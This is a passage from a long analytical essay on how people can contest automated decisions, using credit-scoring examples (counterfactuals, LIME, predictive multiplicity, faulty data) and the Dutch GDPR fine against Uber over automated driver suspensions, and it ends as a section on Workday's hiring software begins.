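### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know in advance who will, so it lends to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions the bank could make about Vera.

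The normatively correct decision depends on what the bank really wants to know, which is whether Vera would repay. If she would, the correct decision is to lend. "Normative" here refers to the bank's own goal, whether or not that goal is good.

The epistemically correct decision is to lend if *p(x)* > τ, where *p(x)* is the true probability that someone with the applicant's true characteristics *x* would repay, and τ is the threshold, here 0.8.

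The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of that probability and on the data in the bank's file, which may be wrong. The bank lends if *p̂(x̃)* > τ, where the hat marks an estimate and the tilde marks recorded data.

Suppose 75 of every 100 people in Vera's true circumstances would repay, and she is one of the 75. The normatively correct decision is to lend, because she would repay, but the epistemically correct decision is to refuse, because 75% is below the threshold. If the model estimates her chance at 60%, its estimate is 15 points too low but still leads to the epistemically correct decision.

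Freiesleben and colleagues use these distinctions to rank four kinds of error an applicant might expose, from the strongest ground for reversing the decision to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether Vera would repay | Relevant facts the model never saw |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given her true characteristics and the bank's threshold | Wrong data in her file, or predictive multiplicity |
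| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for somebody similar to her | A counterfactual or an anchor |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for somebody similar to her | LIME |

If the bank's data are correct, an error at the epistemic level implies an error at both levels below it. But an error at the top, normative level doesn't imply an epistemic error. Vera's refusal is normatively wrong but epistemically right, as are the refusals of the other 74 people like her who would have repaid. A bank with an 80% threshold has accepted such refusals. It could hardly promise to reverse them all, because it doesn't know which 75 of the 100 applicants would have repaid.

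### Why an explanation is weak evidence

Vera's counterfactual looks like strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the bank should have approved her loan. Two people who differ only in that one asks for 38 marks more should get the same decision, and if either deserves to be refused, it should be the one who wants more money. But the bank can reply that its mistake was to approve the larger loan, and that it should have refused both.

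Freiesleben and colleagues show that this reply can be correct. They imagine applicants who differ only in one characteristic, *x*, which ranges from 0 to 1 and could represent financial strength. The true probability of repayment equals *x*, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate rises twice as fast as it should up to *x* = 0.5 and then falls, so it approves people with *x* between 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows five applicants.

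| *x* | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Epistemically correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.49 | 49% | 98% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

An applicant refused at 0.20 learns that the model would have approved someone at 0.26. The two are very similar, so one of the decisions must be wrong, but the mistake is the approval and the refusal was correct.

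LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a decision by running the model on many slightly altered versions of the applicant and fitting a straight-line formula to the results. Each characteristic gets a weight, which shows whether it raises or lowers the estimate for similar applicants. For Vera, the requested amount got a weight of +0.06, so asking for more improved her chances. This conflicts with the reasonable intuition that a bigger loan is riskier. If the formula fits the model closely, the conflict shows that some of the model's estimates for applicants similar to Vera are wrong; otherwise, the weight may be an error in LIME's approximation.

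Wrong estimates can lead to the right decisions. Around *x* = 0.60, the model's estimate falls as financial strength rises, which is backwards, but the model correctly approves everyone nearby. Similarly, a model whose estimate fell from 35% at *x* = 0.1 to 25% at *x* = 0.3 would have the relationship backwards but would still be right to refuse everyone in between.

An anchor is a rule that practically guarantees the model's decision for similar people. Freiesleben and colleagues extracted one from a simpler tree that refused everyone who had a low code for their current account and wanted more than 31 months to repay. An applicant might respond with their own rule, for example that anyone with enough savings should get the loan. If some people meet both conditions and the applicant's rule is right, the model is wrong about those people.

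Their counterexample for anchors is less convincing. It concerns a person at 0.55, whom the model correctly approves. The model also approves everyone else between 0.25 and 0.75, while the opposing rule is that the bank should refuse anyone below 0.5. The two rules conflict at 0.49, so there is an error nearby, but the opposing rule does not cover the person at 0.55. If a correct rule did cover Vera and required approval, her refusal would be wrong. She could tell this from the refusal letter without the anchor, but she would need proof that the rule is correct, which no explanation of the model can provide.

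This supports their main point about errors of prediction. Discrimination is different, and they leave it aside. According to Huang and Grote, "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to contest a rejection, because an employer is not allowed to use race at all, even if the model was otherwise accurate about the applicant.

An applicant may still need more than the counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose applications for low-skilled service jobs failed because of personality tests. The counterfactual was that he would have got an interview with a better score. He also had to show that the score reflected his illness and that the illness did not affect his work, and he had reports from previous jobs to support the second point.

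The applicant also may not receive the right counterfactual. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept a white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check. A company that chooses which counterfactual to send can easily choose a harmless one, a practice Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

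So Vera's 38 marks should be enough to make the bank look again. They are not enough to get her the loan.

### When 35 models out of 100 would approve

The bank could have trained a different model. Suppose it repeats its usual process 100 times, varying the sample of old files, the technical settings and the random numbers that training uses, and gets 100 models that perform about equally well. Of these, 35 would approve Vera's loan and 65 would refuse it.

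Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the smaller share her conflict ratio:

*c* = min(number that approve, number that refuse) / number of models = 35/100 = 0.35

Disagreement among the models can range from 0, when they all agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The usual statistics don't reveal it because, as *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) points out, two models can be equally accurate for every group and still be wrong about different people.

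Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the conflict ratio sets a lower bound on the chance of an epistemically wrong decision. In Vera's case, either approval or refusal is correct. If approval is correct, 65 of the 100 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 35 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong.

The proof assumes that the data in her file are correct and that the bank has no good reason to think the model it used is better than the others. The 100 models must also be a random sample of those the process could have produced. Even then, 35% is an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

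The theorem's 35% is an average over models the bank might have used, including those that would have approved Vera. She already knows that the bank used one of the 65 that refuse her, so the theorem doesn't show that her refusal has at least a 35% chance of being wrong.

Suppose the models split 35 to 65 on each of 1,000 applicants, and approval is correct for 200 of them. The bank picks a model at random for each person.

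| | Approval is correct | Refusal is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bank approves | 70 | 280 |
| Bank refuses | 130 | 520 |

The bank makes 410 wrong decisions out of 1,000, or 41%, which is above the bound. But 280 of these are loans it should have refused. The other 130 are mistaken refusals, which are 20% of the 650 refusals it makes. If refusal were correct for all 1,000 applicants, the bank would still be wrong about the 350 people it gave loans to. The theorem could therefore hold even if there were no chance that Vera's refusal was wrong.

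The conflict ratio also doesn't show which decision most of the models reached. If 65 models had approved Vera and the bank had used one of the 35 that refused her, her ratio would still be 0.35, but she would have a much better argument. A bank that discloses multiplicity should report how many models approved the applicant and how many refused. It should also show how far apart the estimates are, because, as Freiesleben and colleagues note, models can disagree for two reasons. The estimates may all be close to the threshold, say between 78% and 82%, so that Vera is a borderline applicant and neither decision would be a bad one. Or some estimates may be 40% and others 95%, which suggests that the bank knows very little about people like her.

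### Is an arbitrary refusal a wrong?

Perhaps Vera could complain that the refusal was arbitrary, without having to show that it was probably mistaken. Another run of the same process might have given her the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who call this problem a "crisis of justifiability".

According to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Creel and Hellman hold that isolated arbitrary decisions are not wrong in themselves unless some other right requires the decision to be non-arbitrary. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that, in the case of hiring, their reason is that an applicant whom one employer rejects arbitrarily can apply to many others. The harm is greater when many institutions use the same model. Vera will probably find a bank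 that approves her if she can go to ten with different models, but if all ten buy their scores from the same agency, one arbitrary choice shuts her out of all of them.

The bank may also have had a reason for its choice of model. It might have chosen the one with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups, as American law encourages. Vera would then be unlucky, but the choice that led to her refusal would not have been arbitrary.

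Another reply is that the bank should not have stopped with 100 models that disagree. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that if two models disagree substantially about many people, the bank can use the disagreement to improve at least one of them. It first finds the people to whom model A gives clearly higher estimates than model B. Suppose 1,000 of its past borrowers fit this description, and their average estimated chance of repaying is 85% under A and 65% under B. If 700 of them repaid, A was 15 points too high on average. Subtracting 15 points from each of A's estimates for this group lowers its mean squared error there by 0.15², or 0.0225. The bank then looks for the next large group on which the models disagree and repeats the process until hardly any disagreement is left.

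*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tried this on five datasets, including German Credit and COMPAS. Disagreeing pairs of models quickly became almost identical.

This makes it harder for an applicant to complain about multiplicity as an unavoidable feature of prediction, but easier to complain that a bank failed to reconcile its models. The method has limits for lenders. Like Upstart, the bank knows only whether the people it lent to repaid. The corrected model also need not be the same type as the original, so a readable scorecard might end up with a long list of adjustments. And Roth and colleagues promise only that the models will agree. If every model gives Vera a 70% chance of repaying, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

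The models will still disagree about a small number of people. Roth and colleagues admit they can say nothing about such a person's true probability. They suggest expert review or giving the person the benefit of the doubt, which is practical because there are few such cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, which deals with medicine, also recommends passing unstable cases to a human.

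That seems about right for Vera. A 35 to 65 split is a good reason for a loan officer to read her file, but not enough to approve the loan.

### Wrong data

Suppose the bank's file is out of date. Vera earns 2,000 marks a month, and the file lists monthly debt payments of 900 marks, or 45% of her income. But she paid off her car last spring, so she now pays 700 marks, or 35%. If the model refuses her at 45% and approves her at 35%, Freiesleben and colleagues consider the refusal epistemically contestable.

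This argument assumes that the model is right, whereas the argument from multiplicity assumed that the data were right and the model might not be. The assumption helps Vera because the bank can't easily dispute it. The bank would have to say that its own model gives the wrong answer when someone enters the correct facts.

Such mistakes can come from duplicate entries in a credit history, or from court records that belong to somebody else with the same name. Vera would notice most of them immediately if she could see her file. A counterfactual is a poor way to find them, as Huang and Grote show with a similar example about a mortgage. The applicant can work out that something is wrong if she learns that she would have passed with debt repayments below 40% of her income, because hers already are. But if she learns only that she would have passed with a larger deposit, she will start saving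 without discovering the error. Huang and Grote suggest that the bank ask applicants to confirm their data.

Some errors in a refused applicant's file won't help her contest the decision. If the bank has her old telephone number and correcting it doesn't change the result, the error doesn't show that the decision was wrong. She can find out whether a correction changes the result only if the bank runs the model again.

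### Facts the model never saw

The file may also be accurate but incomplete. Vera has signed a contract for a permanent job that starts next month, and the model has no input for future jobs. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, meaning evidence that would change the epistemically correct decision if the bank took it into account. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, associated with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

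Of the 100 people in Vera's circumstances, 75 would repay. Suppose 40 have a signed job contract, and 38 of these (95%) would repay. Of the other 60, 37 (about 62%) would repay. If the bank doesn't look at the contracts, it refuses all 100, including the 75 who would have repaid. If it does, it lends to the 40, two of whom default, and refuses the 60, 37 of whom would have repaid. The number of normatively wrong decisions falls from 75 to 39.

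When a bank knows the true probabilities of repayment and lends above a threshold of 50%, extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof of this for any threshold, but it does not hold in general for others. For example, if 82 of 100 applicants would repay and the bank can't tell them apart, it lends to all of them at an 80% threshold and is wrong 18 times. If a new fact then splits them into 50 with a 90% chance of repaying and 50 with a 74% chance, the bank refuses the second group, 37 of whom would have repaid. Five of the first group default, so the bank is wrong 42 times.

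The evidence was still worth having. A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment treats a default as four times as bad as a lost customer. Measured in lost customers, its losses fall from 18 × 4 = 72 to 5 × 4 + 37 = 57, even though it now refuses 37 people who would have repaid. The corrected claim, which is enough for the argument, is that extra evidence never increases the expected harm as long as the threshold reflects how bad the bank thinks each mistake is.

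In practice, nobody has a model that estimates how much a job contract raises the chance for a person like Vera, so she has to persuade a loan officer that it raises hers above 80%, and the officer has to guess. She will also bring the contract but not the letter about her new employer's financial trouble. The principle of total evidence covers both documents, so the officer is entitled to ask questions.

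Explanations are more useful here than Freiesleben and colleagues' title suggests. Huang and Grote imagine a patient, Yaojun, whom a model rates as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue. He learns that the rating would have been lower if he were not vegan. The model has presumably picked up a link between vegan diets and a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. If he knows enough about iron, the counterfactual lets him see which of the many facts about himself is worth mentioning, although it doesn't prove that the model is wrong about him.

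### What disclosure would cost

Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to see the data the bank used, learn how much the predictions of equally good models differ in their case, try out other inputs, and submit further evidence. They argue that the GDPR may already require all of this.

Showing applicants their data is the obvious first step. It is inexpensive, and an error in the file gives a clearer reason to reverse a refusal than any other evidence discussed here.

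To try out other inputs, an applicant needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. Huang and Grote propose a similar "multi-shot" approach, in which the applicant chooses a limited number of counterfactuals to test. With ten queries, Vera could correct her car loan, add her new salary, and change her age and sex separately and together, and still have five left. Because she chooses what to test, the bank can't select only the counterfactuals that suit it.

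The limit on queries protects the bank's secrets and other people's privacy. Suppose the bank's formula is a weighted sum of 20 inputs. Anyone who can see exact scores could work out the formula with 21 well-chosen queries. If the bank answered only yes or no, it would reveal much less, but Vera wouldn't learn whether she was getting closer to approval. With more complicated models, repeated queries can also reveal information about people in the training data. Alfrink and colleagues suggest letting a trusted third party inspect whatever the company has a legitimate reason to keep secret.

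People who know how a model works can also game it. If applicants learn that asking for 1,382 marks works better than asking for 1,344, many will ask for 1,382. Huang and Grote point out that better-off applicants can usually do this more easily, so disclosure could increase inequality. But the risk depends on the model. If applicants can improve their scores only by paying off debts, the bank should welcome their doing so.

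Disclosing multiplicity takes more work, because the bank has to train many models. The bank could also easily hide the disagreement between them by training them all on the same data. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data, built so that half the people could not be classified better than by a coin toss. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 records, varying only the settings and the random numbers, the trees tended to agree even about these people. When they trained just 200 trees, each on a different random sample of 800 of those records, the conflict ratios were roughly right.

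It could also find more disagreement by including less accurate models. In their test on American employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues counted every model within 10 percentage points of the best, which was 77.6% accurate. A bank could fairly say that a model with 68% accuracy is not equally good and that its prediction in Vera's favor should not count.

Frohnapfel and colleagues would give the conflict ratio to the organisation that uses the model, and not necessarily to the applicant. Someone at the bank could then set aside the cases on which the model is unreliable. To estimate the workload, the bank could calculate what they call δ-ambiguity, the share of applicants whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. Vera would not have to ask, but she would depend on the bank to act on a number she never sees.

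The burden on the applicant may be the proposal's most serious drawback. Vera has to know which questions to ask, and Huang and Grote compare her to a patient who can't think what might explain a headache until a doctor asks the right questions. They suggest providing case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes. For a loan of 1,344 marks, an hour of a case worker's time might cost more than the bank would earn in interest. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't afford to support challenges, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

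They also assume that the bank wants to hear from Vera and that both sides have the same aim, since the bank wants to lend to people who will repay and she wants to show that she will. Huang and Grote assume the two sides are in conflict, which is probably more realistic for small loans, because a bank with plenty of other applicants loses little by refusing a good one.

### Challenging the rule

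Freiesleben and colleagues define a correct decision by the bank's own standards, so their argument is hard for the bank to dismiss, but Vera can't use it to dispute those standards. She might think an 80% threshold is too high for small loans, or that a bank should not judge people by their neighbourhood. If historical discrimination made it harder for people like her to repay, the true probabilities of repayment will reflect that, and a refusal can be epistemically correct and still unjust. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge such objections and leave them to research on fairness.

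Many of these objections are also hard to make alone. According to the published error rates, Vera's tree refused 37 of the 140 good credit risks in the test set, while the simpler tree that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on the same data refused only 10. The bank could reply that the simpler tree also approved 44 of the 60 bad risks, compared with 27 for Vera's tree. This is a real argument about which rule a bank should use, but Vera could never start it from her own file. The 38 marks prove little about her refusal, but they would be useful evidence in that argument because they show that the tree has learned something silly about loan amounts.

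Several of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied called for class actions, partly because an algorithm is likely to affect people as members of a group. Some proposed letting people challenge an algorithm's design, including its training data and decision rules. Victoria's information commissioner would have allowed challenges by people whom an algorithm might affect in future. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing individual appeals, so that people can compare their treatment and find others with the same complaint.

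Australia had already shown how little individual appeals may achieve. Over four years, the government used an automated system, now known as robo-debt, to compare welfare payments with tax returns and send people demands for money. The law required the government to prove each debt, but it pressed recipients to prove they owed nothing. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, on grounds that applied to the whole system. The government cancelled their debts but kept sending letters to everyone else. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund the payments only after a class action.

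## Suspended Uber drivers: what counts as human review

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, about how Uber suspended drivers. It filed the complaint on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch data protection authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000.

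### Suspension by software

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them. If it detected signs of fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. These signs included taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, and to a permanent one if they persisted. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

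Two of the other matters in the French complaint had already led to fines. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the two breaches behind the new fine. Uber broke the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR on solely automated decisions with serious effects, and it gave drivers less information about those decisions than Article 13 requires. The Dutch authority accepts that Uber has since stopped both practices.

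Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled on the fine. In a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), Uber said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that the company's safeguards include human reviews and a chance for drivers to appeal. Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The authority says that Uber did automate permanent deactivations, for drivers with low ratings. Uber's internal records should be able to settle this factual dispute.

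Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It cites 126 people deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that figure covers only one year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority has not published a total, and the 171 complainants are not a count of suspended drivers, since their complaint also concerned data transfers and information. The authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at about 1.85% of that turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%. The final amount may be lower, since courts have annulled, or companies are still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators have announced.

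The finding does not depend on how accurate the fraud detection was, because Article 22 is about how a company reaches a decision. The authority did not have to show that any suspended driver was innocent. Even if the software had correctly flagged 99 drivers in every 100, Uber would have broken the same rule in all 100 cases.

Accurate fraud detection protects passengers, but it still matters whether someone hears from drivers before they are suspended. Suppose the system is right about 99 of 100 drivers, and the hundredth took a detour because the police had closed a road. That driver could easily have explained the detour, but Uber had nobody to hear the explanation before the driver's income stopped. The other 99 also lost their income before anyone had heard their side.

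### The risk team in Kraków

The Dutch authority found no human involvement. A company that employs reviewers and says they looked at every case is harder to judge. The Amsterdam courts had to judge such a case when four drivers challenged their permanent deactivation for alleged fraud. Uber had told all four that its decision was final and had given three of them no details of the alleged fraud.

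Uber said that its fraud detection software, which applied dozens of rules, only flagged cases. A specialised team then investigated each one, following internal protocols that required them to consider other facts as well. Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. In 2021 the district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, and rejected the drivers' claim.

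On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, explains that Uber had not shown that its risk team's work in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its final decision on that conversation. The fourth driver lost, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which made it plausible that a person had really decided.

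The two courts heard about much the same procedure, but the district court relied on Uber's description of it, while the Court of Appeal wanted to know what the reviewers had done in these particular cases. The second approach is better, because a rule that two people must agree makes no difference if they always agree with the software. An interview is only rough evidence of a real review, though. An employee might interview a driver after making up their mind, and a careful colleague might clear a driver using only the trip records. The share of alarms that reviewers dismiss would be more informative. If the team had examined 1,000 alarms and dismissed 150, it would be hard to call its work symbolic. If it had dismissed none, either every alarm was correct or the reviewers were approving whatever the software flagged.

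The Court of Appeal also ruled that Uber had to explain its automated decisions to the drivers. In linked cases about Uber and a rival company, Ola, it rejected the argument that explanations would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters escape detection. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court found it disproportionate to withhold the information, given the harm unexplained dismissals do. The companies had to disclose which factors they considered and roughly how much weight each one had. The ruling came almost two years before the CJEU's judgment in CK's case.

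The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### Why a token review does not count

Deactivating a driver's account is easily serious enough for Article 22, since it ends a contract and cuts off a source of income. Most disputes are therefore about whether the decision was "solely" automated.

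Read literally, the word would let a company escape the ban by having someone click "approve" on every case. Rijo explains that European data protection authorities ruled this out in 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than "a token review" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority added in a March 2025 draft that reviewers must use this power when a case calls for it.

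A reviewer with 20 seconds per case would probably fail this test, even with full formal authority. A reviewer who sees only the software's conclusion would probably fail too, because they would have nothing to compare it with.

The Court of Appeal held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. A company that hires competent reviewers is then no longer subject to the ban on such decisions and no longer has to give this explanation, so it has a reason to add reviewers that has little to do with protecting drivers. A driver may then know less about a decision made by two employees and a program than about one made by the program alone. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap, but only for high-risk systems. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court's reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision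 that a person formally makes, and those affected have just as much interest in knowing how it works. The Austrian data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

The law assumes that a competent person with enough authority will notice when software is wrong. Ben Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to the software's bad advice, override its good advice, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Green also argues that oversight rules make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to use flawed software and someone junior to blame when it fails. Green proposes that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before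 it uses the software, and submit that evidence to public review.

A later experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports this. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so having a human make the final decision did not remove the discrimination.

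In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, during a period when a technical fault caused the county's software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong.

The difference may be that the hotline staff had information of their own from speaking to the caller. The participants in the European experiment had little besides the file and the advice. If so, the Court of Appeal was right to care whether anyone had contacted the drivers, because a reviewer in Kraków who sees only the same trip data as the software cannot find out about a closed road.

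*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that human review will make a company's decisions more accurate, but a weaker reason to abolish it. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud, and 900 of them are guilty. Reviewers clear 60 of the 100 innocent drivers, but also mistakenly clear 90 of the guilty ones. Review has then lowered the number of correct decisions from 900 to 870, even though it has reduced the number of innocent drivers still flagged from 100 to 40.

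| | Software alone | With reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty drivers suspended | 900 | 810 |
| Innocent drivers suspended | 100 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 87% |

The reviewers lower accuracy by three percentage points but save 60 innocent drivers from losing their income. They do more good than harm if suspending an innocent driver is more than 1.5 times as bad as letting a guilty one keep driving.

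### What makes a process seem fair

A company might also want human review because people find it fairer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* with 267 participants recruited online. Each read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank's algorithm had rejected. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, whether and how Kim could contest the rejection, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

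Explanations made participants think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and a right to contest made them think the procedure was fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed. A Bayesian analysis gave evidence that there was no effect, finding the results about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. Participants' views of the procedure predicted their overall judgement of fairness more strongly than their views of the information did.

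The appeal took one of two forms. In one, Kim could object and submit new information, and the same system would reconsider. In the other, a different person would make a new decision using the original information. Participants then rated how much the process let Kim express a view and influence the outcome, on a scale from −3 to 3.

| | No appeal | Same system, new information | New person, same information |
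|---|---|---|---|
| Kim could express a view | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Both appeals helped, but every score remained negative. One explanation may be that neither let Kim present new evidence to someone new, which is what a suspended driver would want. The study did not test that combination.

The result for oversight applies to a fairly weak version of it, in which an employee looks only at uncertain cases. When asked what would have made the process fairer, 75 of the 267 participants suggested more human involvement, including 13 who thought a person should always make the final decision. However, 47 saw the speed of a process without people as an advantage. Yurrita and colleagues cite one earlier study which found that public employees thought decisions fairer when people and algorithms made them together, and another that found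 no such effect.

Participants spent about eight minutes reading about somebody else's loan, so they may not have reacted as Kim would. More importantly, they rated an appeal they had only read about, and would presumably have given the same score to one that never succeeded. We can only find out whether an appeal protects anyone by looking at how it works in practice.

### Counting appeals

Assessing an appeals process requires at least three numbers: how many people appeal, how many succeed, and how long appeals take. Few companies publish them, but American health insurers must report the first two for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. These insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, they handled about 53 million requests in 2024 and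 refused about 4.1 million in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 11.5% of the refusals, and about 81% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

Of every 1,000 refusals, insurers reversed about 93 on appeal and upheld 22. Nobody appealed against the other 885, so you can learn little from the success rate of appeals alone. The figures cover all refusals, whether staff, software or both made them, so they do not measure how often algorithms are wrong.

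The 81% reversal rate applies only to refusals that were appealed, and people who appeal are not a random sample. They probably have stronger cases on average, or more determined doctors. If everyone had appealed, the reversal rate would have been about 9% if every unchallenged refusal was correct, and about 98% if every one was a mistake. The published numbers are compatible with anything in between. Some refusals may also have been reversed because the doctor later supplied missing paperwork, in which case the original refusal was reasonable given what the insurer had at the time.

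An insurer could narrow this range by having independent doctors review a random sample of the unchallenged refusals. If the doctors would reverse 40% of the sample, the total would be about 45%.

Even without such a sample, the figures suggest that appeals work well for the few patients who use them but do not help with almost nine in ten refusals. Some patients may not know they can appeal, and others may be too ill to try. Some people in other settings are probably unaware of their options too. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision.

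The speed of an appeal matters because a late reversal may be useless. Medicare Advantage insurers generally have 72 hours to decide an urgent appeal about treatment the patient has not yet received, but up to 30 days to decide an ordinary one, which is a long wait for someone who needs rehabilitation after a stroke.

Uber's reply to the fine relies on drivers being able to appeal, and the same numbers would show how useful an appeal is. If a suspension for suspected fraud lasts two days and an appeal takes five, hardly anyone will appeal, and the low appeal rate will not show whether the suspensions were justified. Uber would also need to report how many suspended drivers it reinstated, with or without an appeal, and how many days of income they lost.

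### Reforms in the UK and the EU

Many of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked in London, and British law has since moved away from the rule they relied on. On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Rijo explains that companies may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, except when they use sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention.

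For a driver, this means a person may become involved only after the suspension, and only if the driver asks. This is much cheaper for the company, and it may be adequate for a driver who knows the rules and can wait a few days. But the protection then depends almost entirely on how many drivers appeal and how quickly they get an answer.

The EU may make a more limited change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would explicitly let a company rely on software alone even if a human could have made the decision. Now, if a human could have made it, the company has a harder time arguing that automation is "necessary" for a contract. When the Dutch authority announced Uber's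 fine, this part of the package was still a proposal, although the EU had already adopted the separate amendments to the AI Act.

The wording could matter a great deal to a current collective claim against Uber in the Netherlands. According to De Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also violates Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay for each trip and assigns them passengers. Uber could have someone look at each suspension, but it could hardly have an employee review every fare before the car arrives. If the court decides that these decisions about pay and passengers are significant, Uber will need one of the exceptions, and the foundation says that none applies.

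## Workday's hiring software: who answers for a rejection

Uber ran its own software on its own drivers and kept the records, so the Dutch authority could easily decide which company to fine. In hiring, a vendor usually develops the model and an employer uses it to sort applicants. The applicants' data may belong to the employer but sit on the vendor's servers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the federal court in San Francisco is considering who answers for a rejection under this arrangement.

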